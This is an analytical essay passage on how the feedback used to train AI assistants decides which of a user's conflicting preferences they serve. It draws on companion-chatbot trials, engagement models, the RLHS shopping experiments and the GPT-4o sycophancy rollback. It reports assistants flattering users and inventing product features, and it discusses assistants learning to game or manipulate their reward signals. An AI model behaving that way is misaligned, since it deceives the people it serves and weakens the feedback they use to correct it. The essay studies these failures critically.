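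In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, called a steering vector. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a relationship. The coldest was formal and did none of this. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or politics.

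At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew somewhat faster over the month. At the end, their interest in seeking AI companionship in future was nearly 6 points higher than that of people with cold versions, after adjusting for initial interest.

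Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting and liking diverging. For 23% of participants, the measure of wanting the AI rose while the measure of liking it fell. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

The month of warm conversation did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with cold conversation. This makes it harder to argue that they wanted the AI more because they had discovered it was good for them. The moderately warm version increased wanting the most, and the warmest put some people off.

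Because assignment was random, the AI's manner probably caused the difference in what people wanted. But the main comparison is between warm and cold versions, so part of the 6 points could come from cold versions making AI company less attractive. In a second study, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and warmth had no clear effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later. People in the longer study ended up more interested than people in the shorter one, but they weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. It seems that repeated conversation can shift what people say they want from AI, by a modest amount on average.

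Smaller studies also find that people's reactions vary widely. According to *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 of 89 participants in one group felt more attached to AI at the end than at the start. On average, though, participants still disagreed that they felt attached.

### Learning what one likes

A preference can also change because someone learns something, as when Russell's reluctant eater tasted durian. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then assigned partners at random regardless of their answers. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who texted with an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who texted with a human.

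The reported group sizes suggest that the human conversations caused most of the gap, rather than AI drawing people in. They imply that about 68% of the people who got an AI had wanted one beforehand, as had about 62% of those who got a human. The overall preference for AI hardly moved after a conversation with an AI, but fell by about 17 percentage points after a conversation with a human. The comparison is rough, because the first question was about the conversation people were about to have and the second was about a later one.

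People's expectations help to explain this. Those who talked to a human found their partner less judgmental than they had expected, and those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than expected, including people who had wanted a human. Both groups may have corrected a mistaken belief about the kind of partner they had, which is a fairly innocent way for preferences to change.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is more worrying than the result from the five-minute conversations, because the shift happened over weeks and was away from human company. It still doesn't show whether people had learned that the AI was useful or had just got used to it. If someone has learned that the AI helps her,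 she should be able to say how, and she should benefit from using it. Someone who has only formed a habit may want it more without being better off, as seems to have happened to some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Influence that people seek

It would be strange to object to every AI that changes what people want. A good literature teacher hopes her pupils will come to enjoy books they now find dull. People go to therapy to stop wanting or fearing certain things. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

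Kanwal and Tran add that many institutions deliberately shape preferences. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and modern schools try to teach fairness, tolerance and self-control. Public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation helped produce the wish to smoke.

An assistant can't avoid influencing people's preferences just by withholding its opinion. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. So an assistant that offers Alice three dinners and records her choice has already had some effect on what she will want next week.

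These points are enough to reject a general ban, but not to justify everything an engaging chatbot does. Pupils and patients usually know that someone is trying to change them, and roughly in what direction, but Bob doesn't. A company may also profit when its users want more of its product, whether or not the change is good for them. Schools and clinics can have bad incentives too, but they can't usually adjust their methods to each person thousands of times a day.

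### Comparing tests of legitimate influence

Carroll and colleagues discuss three standards for acceptable influence. Under the first, the AI acts only when every version of the person prefers its action to inaction. Under the second, it keeps her preferences on the course they would have taken without it. Under the third, it follows her meta-preferences about how she should change. Their model can't represent meta-preferences directly, so they suggest extending it to let a person evaluate a change from one reward function to another.

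Kanwal and Tran combine several conditions in the constraints described earlier. The table below applies five tests separately to Bob, Diana and someone who asks an AI for help with a fear of flying.

| Test | Bob's conversion | Diana's nudge | Help with a fear of flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible self prefers it to inaction | fails | fails | probably passes |
| Her preferences end up where they would have without the AI | fails | fails | fails if it works |
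| She wanted this change beforehand | fails | passes if she asked for nudges | passes |
| She approves afterwards | passes | passes | passes if it works |
| It doesn't depend on false beliefs | fails if the theories are false | passes if the trainer is honest | passes if the AI is honest |

Later approval is the weakest test on its own, because successful manipulation also produces it. Holding preferences to their natural course is too strict, since it rules out help that someone has asked for. It also requires designers to know how those preferences would have developed without the AI. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If someone has relied on an assistant since childhood, there may be no sensible way to say what they would have wanted without it.

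Asking permission beforehand seems the best starting point, especially combined with honesty. It distinguishes the fear of flying from Bob's conversion, and it makes Diana's case depend on what she told her trainer before she got tired. But it would exclude some valuable changes that nobody thinks to request. A person who has never heard opera can't ask an assistant to help her love it, and the client who endorses his unhealthy thoughts won't ask a chatbot to question them. An assistant could openly mention opera or raise a doubt, then let the person decide whether to continue. This would also be influence, but the person could see it and refuse it.

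Permission also loses some of its value if the AI has already influenced the person to give it. If a companion chatbot makes someone miss its company and then asks whether she would like to grow closer, she will probably say yes. The person should therefore give permission before using the system for long, or after a break from it.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about facts, and a better experiment could reduce it. Researchers could first ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would resent, then randomly assign them to use a warm assistant, a plain one or none. After several months, those with an assistant would stop using it for a few weeks. The researchers would then tell them what the developers had trained the assistant to maximise and how their wants had changed compared with those of people without one, and ask whether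 they approved of the changes.

If people had welcomed the change in advance, benefited from it, and still approved after the break and the explanation, the influence would look much like teaching. If their approval faded during the break, or when they learned how the assistant worked, it would look more like Bob's conversion. The group without an assistant would show how much preferences change anyway, which the trials with warm and cold chatbots couldn't.

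If someone objects to a change in her preferences beforehand but, fully informed, is glad of it afterward, whether an AI may make that change depends on how much weight her earlier and later selves each deserve. No experiment would settle that. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive rule for it, but they point out that people help their friends in acceptable ways without one.

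Alice's case is easier than that. If she asks her assistant to help her enjoy vegetables, it can suggest recipes, remind her of the ones she liked and tell her that tastes often take time to change. She asked for this influence and can see how it works. But she never asked the assistant to soothe her worries about her health, which would require playing down a real risk. Her satisfaction afterwards wouldn't make up for that, because the assistant would have produced it by removing her reason to object.

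## How the choice of feedback decides which preference an AI serves

Alice's assistant learned to soothe her because its developers rewarded it for her satisfaction. If they had rewarded it for her judgment of each month's meals, it would probably have learned something else. Developers can train an assistant only on records of what Alice did or said at particular moments, not directly on what she wants. When her preferences at different moments conflict, the choice of moment decides which preference the assistant serves.

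The guest with the nuts shows how much the timing of feedback matters. By the earlier figures, she rates eating at −1 an hour before the party and at +2 with the bowl in front of her. If she looks back the next morning and counts the pleasure and the downside in full, her rating is 6 − 8 = −2. All three ratings are honest, but an assistant trained on the ones she gives at the table will keep filling the bowl, while one trained on either of the others will take it away.

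Developers can combine several ratings, but then they have to choose weights. If the rating at the table gets weight w and the morning rating gets the rest, eating scores

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

which is positive when w is above 1/2. Moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 therefore reverses what the assistant does, although the guest's ratings are the same as before. The weights matter only because her ratings conflict. If she likes the salad at the table and is still glad of it in the morning, any mixture will favour serving it.

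### When the longest visit is worth nothing

Many online services learn from engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or read. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl. To set aside greed, the paper assumes that the service aims only to make its users happy.

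In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as videos or posts. Each item is worth v to her planning self for as long as she is interested, and her time is worth W elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability q. Once she has lost interest she would like to leave, but with probability p the item she has just seen appeals to her tempted self, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. These extra items give her planning self nothing and cost her W each. On average,

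items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants 5 items on average, which are worth 10 to her after subtracting the value of her time. The rest depends on p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Extra items | Length of visit | Value to her planning self |
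|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises any further, a visit does her more harm than good. She foresees this and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a service can vary only p, visits are longest at the value of p where they have no net value to her. If the service keeps making its content more moreish, her visits will lengthen steadily until she suddenly deletes the app.

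The length of her visits doesn't show whether they are good for her, because better content can lengthen them too. With p = 0 and q = 13/14, she also stays for 14 items on average, but the visit is worth 28 to her instead of 1. A browser plug-in designed to protect her would have the same problem if it could observe only her clicks.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her. Suppose gripping items are also somewhat better, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, where she stays for 6 items. But visits are longest when p is about 0.93, where she stays for nearly 19 items and the visit is again worth nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide up to p = 0.5 and a bad one after that, and the service needs other evidence to find out where the change comes.

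The model also covers features such as autoplay and enforced breaks. Take the user with p = 0.9 and suppose that a pause always gives her planning self a chance to leave after at most three extra items. The average number of extra items falls from 9 to

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 2.4

so the visit is worth about 7.6 to her instead of 1. But it is also only about half as long, and a service that tests the pause by its effect on engagement will remove it.

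The model assumes that the user predicts her own behaviour correctly, at least on average, which is why she leaves in time. A naive user would expect to stop after the 5 items she wants, and would keep coming back even at p = 0.95, where she stays for 24 items and each visit leaves her worse off by 9. The service then wouldn't even have her quitting as evidence. The model also assumes that only the planning self's values count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt this view and don't claim to derive it from the model. If the tempted self's enjoyment mattered too, the best visit would be somewhere between 5 and 15 items long.

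### Training the service by turning things down

A user who understands how a service learns might try to teach it by refusing what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead she must plan for this to be worthwhile. In his model, her planning self decides whether to accept a recommendation, but her tempted self decides how long she stays with it. The service tries to maximize the time she stays.

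One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to her and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. She plays eight songs in a row when the service recommends the singer, but only four when it recommends calm music, so the service recommends the singer. To change this, she has to reject a recommendation of the singer, which means she loses 8 now and gains 2 at every later recommendation.

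Shirali measures foresight by an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. If r(calm) and r(singer) are the two values, she refuses only if her horizon is longer than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

With a shorter horizon, she accepts the singer every time, and the service has trained her to suit its own objective. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would need a horizon of 10. Mistakes are therefore hardest to correct when she values the two options almost equally, although she also loses less from each one.

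This threshold applies when people like her are too few to influence the service's default recommendations. If enough other listeners want calm music, the service may offer it anyway. Part of her difficulty is that, until she refuses, the service can't tell her apart from fans who are happy to hear the singer all day.

A small button that says "not this" would help, even if pressing it cost her a little effort. If the effort costs 0.5, the necessary horizon becomes

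(10 − (8 × 4/8 − 0.5)) / (10 − 8) = 3.25

Here 4/8 is the number of calm songs she plays in a row divided by the number of the singer's songs she plays in a row. The button lets her show what kind of listener she is without giving up the singer altogether. She can accept the singer up to about half the time, because each recommendation of the singer then leads to about four songs played on average, no more than a recommendation of calm music does. The effort of pressing the button doesn't help, and if pressing it took no effort, a horizon of 3 would be enough.

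Someone who gives the next step half the weight of the present one has a horizon of only 2, so she fails with or without the button. Refusing items to steer a service works best for people with the most foresight, who presumably need it least. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the service has accurate information about how they behave. His theorem covers such users, though he cites experiments in which real people adjusted their behaviour to influence an algorithm.

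He suggests that the same problem could arise with a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that mostly affirms what a client says may keep the client talking for longer but delay their progress. If its developers reward it for long conversations, the client can push it towards harder questions only by cutting short conversations they enjoy.

### Asking people what they want to see

The service could ask users what they prefer instead of watching what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this idea on Twitter by comparing the tweets its engagement-based algorithm selected with those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said that such tweets made them feel worse about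 the other side. Users did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political tweets to the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues then explored a ranking that followed users' stated preferences. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

Whether that side effect is a fault depends on which preference one consults. A person who rates tweets one by one may prefer the agreeable ones and still want her feed as a whole to include people who disagree with her. "Do you want to see this tweet?" and "What would you like your feed to be like?" both ask for a stated preference, but a ranking based on answers to the first can conflict with answers to the second. The audit shows that people's clicks can conflict with their answers, but not that people were better off after months of reading what they had asked for.

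### Rating advice after the purchase

A rating can also mislead because the person doesn't yet know how things will turn out. A shopper who has just heard that a television has everything she needs will be pleased with the shop's chatbot, whether or not the claim is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. The rating depends on how well the shopper expects the television to suit her, and the chatbot can influence that expectation more easily than the actual outcome.

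One remedy is to let people rate the advice only after they have seen its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. After a customer chooses a television, the simulation shows her whether it has the features she needed, and then she rates the conversation. The simulation may contain errors, but as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

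Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. They scored each outcome as −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when a $400 model would have done scored 0.8. When the assistants were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

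Next, 200 people recruited online each shopped with one of two trained models. They rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
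| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the models. Immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was for the model trained on them, but they clearly did for the other model. It seems a rating can lose much of its value as evidence once developers train a model to raise it.

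These large differences concern mistaken beliefs, not temptation. The experimenters gave each shopper a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution. Someone who orders a burger at midnight usually knows what she is getting. Simulated consequences might remind her how she will feel later, but the designers would have to choose how much later. The next morning she may regret the burger, and in five years, if she resembles the people Kivetz and Keinan studied, she may regret having been so strict. Hindsight also doesn't help when the AI has changed the person who looks back, as it changed Bob.

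Training on hindsight ratings helped less outside shopping. Liang and colleagues ran a standard test of sycophancy, which Anthropic's post on user wellbeing describes as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. The original model's sycophancy rate was 68.5%, compared with 70% for the model trained on immediate ratings and 66.7% for the one trained on hindsight ratings.

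### The update that flattered too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem reached real users through an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become far too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

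OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the nuts example, a different mixture of scores can favour a different answer even if nobody changes their mind about any of the answers.

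OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which mostly reflect immediate reactions. A trial of that kind is unlikely to expose a fault that comes from training on immediate reactions.

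Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's flattery, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible and fits the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

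OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let people volunteer for early trials, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if it does well in user trials. The last promise moves some authority from users to OpenAI's staff. The staff may well be better judges of flattery than someone who has just been flattered, but they could also be wrong about what a particular user would want, and that user has no say in their decision.

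### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI had already published a rule on this in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in the research note *Enterprise Sycophancy*, the assistant may politely push back against a request that "runs counter to the user's best interests". The flattering update came out about ten weeks later. A published rule affects users only if the training signals reward a model for following it.

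In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out simply maximising engagement, but someone still has to decide which of a user's hours were beneficial. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the length of a visit doesn't show this.

On most other matters, OpenAI prefers to let people decide for themselves. A few hard rules always apply, and the rest are defaults that users or developers can change, including the one against sycophancy. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the recommended response is to provide it without a lecture. OpenAI argues that if its models followed only the instructions that served its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

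The Model Spec ranks conflicting instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. This ranking doesn't settle which of Alice's two instructions to follow, because she gave both. A model would have to consider what she meant by the first and whether she wanted it to still apply after the second.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models, comes closer to addressing the conflict within one person. Under it, Claude should consider both a user's immediate desires and the final goals behind them. It should respect her right to decide matters within her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If she asks for code, Claude can simply write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to learn programming.

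The constitution treats reliance in the same way. Relying on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled to.

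These aims are sensible and resemble the view that an AI should serve a person's reflective endorsement, but they conflict when Alice orders a burger at midnight. The burger is her immediate desire, her health is a final goal, and what she eats is clearly her own business. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules in such cases, and admits that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to check. For example, Alice could get a burger in one conversation and a reminder about her health in another that differs only in her tone.

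Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what their users can change, within limits that Anthropic sets. So a company could offer a diet app that doesn't let users lift their restrictions during a late-night conversation, and Alice could sign up for it at breakfast. The app would be a commitment device, though she could still delete it.

Checking whether models follow such documents is harder. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios and reports that its newer models comply better with the Model Spec, though it notes that the comparison is slightly unfair to older models because it judges them by more recent policies. In one test, OpenAI instructs a model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. A scenario like this can show whether a model respects the ranking of instructions in one exchange, but finding out whether someone is glad to have relied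 on the model for six months would require following them for that long.

### Comparing the options

A designer who wants to do better than counting clicks has at least five kinds of feedback to choose from.

| Feedback | Whom it favours | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | The self who is there when the answer arrives | Almost none | It rewards flattery, false hopes and giving in |
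| Delayed rating | The self who looks back | Slow, and few people reply | The date is arbitrary, and the AI may have changed the person by then |
| Stated goals | The planning self | She has to write them and keep them up to date | Goals go stale, or describe the person she would like to be seen as |
| Limits that she sets and can lift | The planning self, though later selves can appeal | Some effort, and a delay when she has a good reason for an exception | Naive people set no limits, and others go elsewhere |
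| Asking | The self who is there when the question comes | Interruptions | Wording and timing can decide the answer |

Delayed ratings give the assistant less information to learn from. If Alice rates each of sixty meals as she eats it, the assistant gets sixty pieces of information. If she rates the whole month, it gets one, and can't tell which meals she was thinking of. Simulated hindsight avoids this problem because it can produce a verdict on every meal, but the quality of those verdicts depends on how accurately it models Alice.

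Stated goals are the only feedback in the table that can describe a life as a whole. "I want to eat well during the week and enjoy myself with friends" gives an assistant much more useful information than a thousand ratings of single dinners. Stated goals are also the easiest feedback to misuse, as when an assistant takes a wish to be more productive literally. And a goal she typed in January may mean little to her by October.

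Limits that people set for themselves have the best real-world evidence, since most of the phone users who could set them did so and kept them for weeks. These limits favour what a person wants when planning ahead, but less heavily than a goal the assistant enforces on its own initiative, because the person chooses each limit and can remove it after a wait.

Asking is the most respectful option in a single case, but it becomes the most tiresome when done habitually. Suppose a wrong decision would leave Alice 5 units worse off, and the annoyance of a question would leave her 0.5 units worse off. If she answers correctly, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong decision is above one in ten. If the assistant asked about every order, she would soon start pressing "yes" without reading.

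An assistant trained on any of these signals could also learn to manipulate it. If it were rewarded for ratings the next morning, it could learn to send a comforting message at breakfast. If its reward depended on whether she met her goals, it could talk her into easier ones, and if it lost reward whenever she hit a limit, it might encourage her to remove the limit. These are versions of the incentive to change people's preferences. A designer can reduce the danger by keeping at least one measure out of training and using it only as a check, roughly as the shopping experiment did with the purchase score.

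A designer can use different feedback for different kinds of request. Thumbs ratings are probably fine for most questions about spelling, train times or software, where people seldom change their minds overnight. To find out where people do change their minds, a company could ask a sample of users for a second rating a week later. If the two ratings agreed in 95% of conversations about travel but only 60% of those about late-night food orders, the company could keep using instant ratings for travel and collect delayed feedback about food. This would cost much less than collecting delayed ratings for every conversation, but it would miss regrets that take years to appear and cases where the assistant has changed the standard the person judges by within the week.

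None of the experiments so far has directly tested the choice of feedback on people with conflicting preferences of their own. The shoppers were given their requirement by somebody else, and the Twitter audit compared selections of tweets without following readers' lives. A better trial would recruit people who want to eat, spend or scroll less, give them assistants trained on different kinds of feedback, and let them switch between assistants every few weeks. Their choice would depend partly on when they made it, so the researchers would have to offer it at both quiet and difficult times.

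Alice's assistant can start with her instruction to refuse fast food, which is a stated goal, and turn it into a limit that she can lift by giving some notice. If it refuses her at midnight, she may well press the thumbs-down button, and training on that one press would teach it to give in. The press is still worth keeping, because the assistant can ask her about the refusal after breakfast. If she is just as annoyed then, the rule needs changing.
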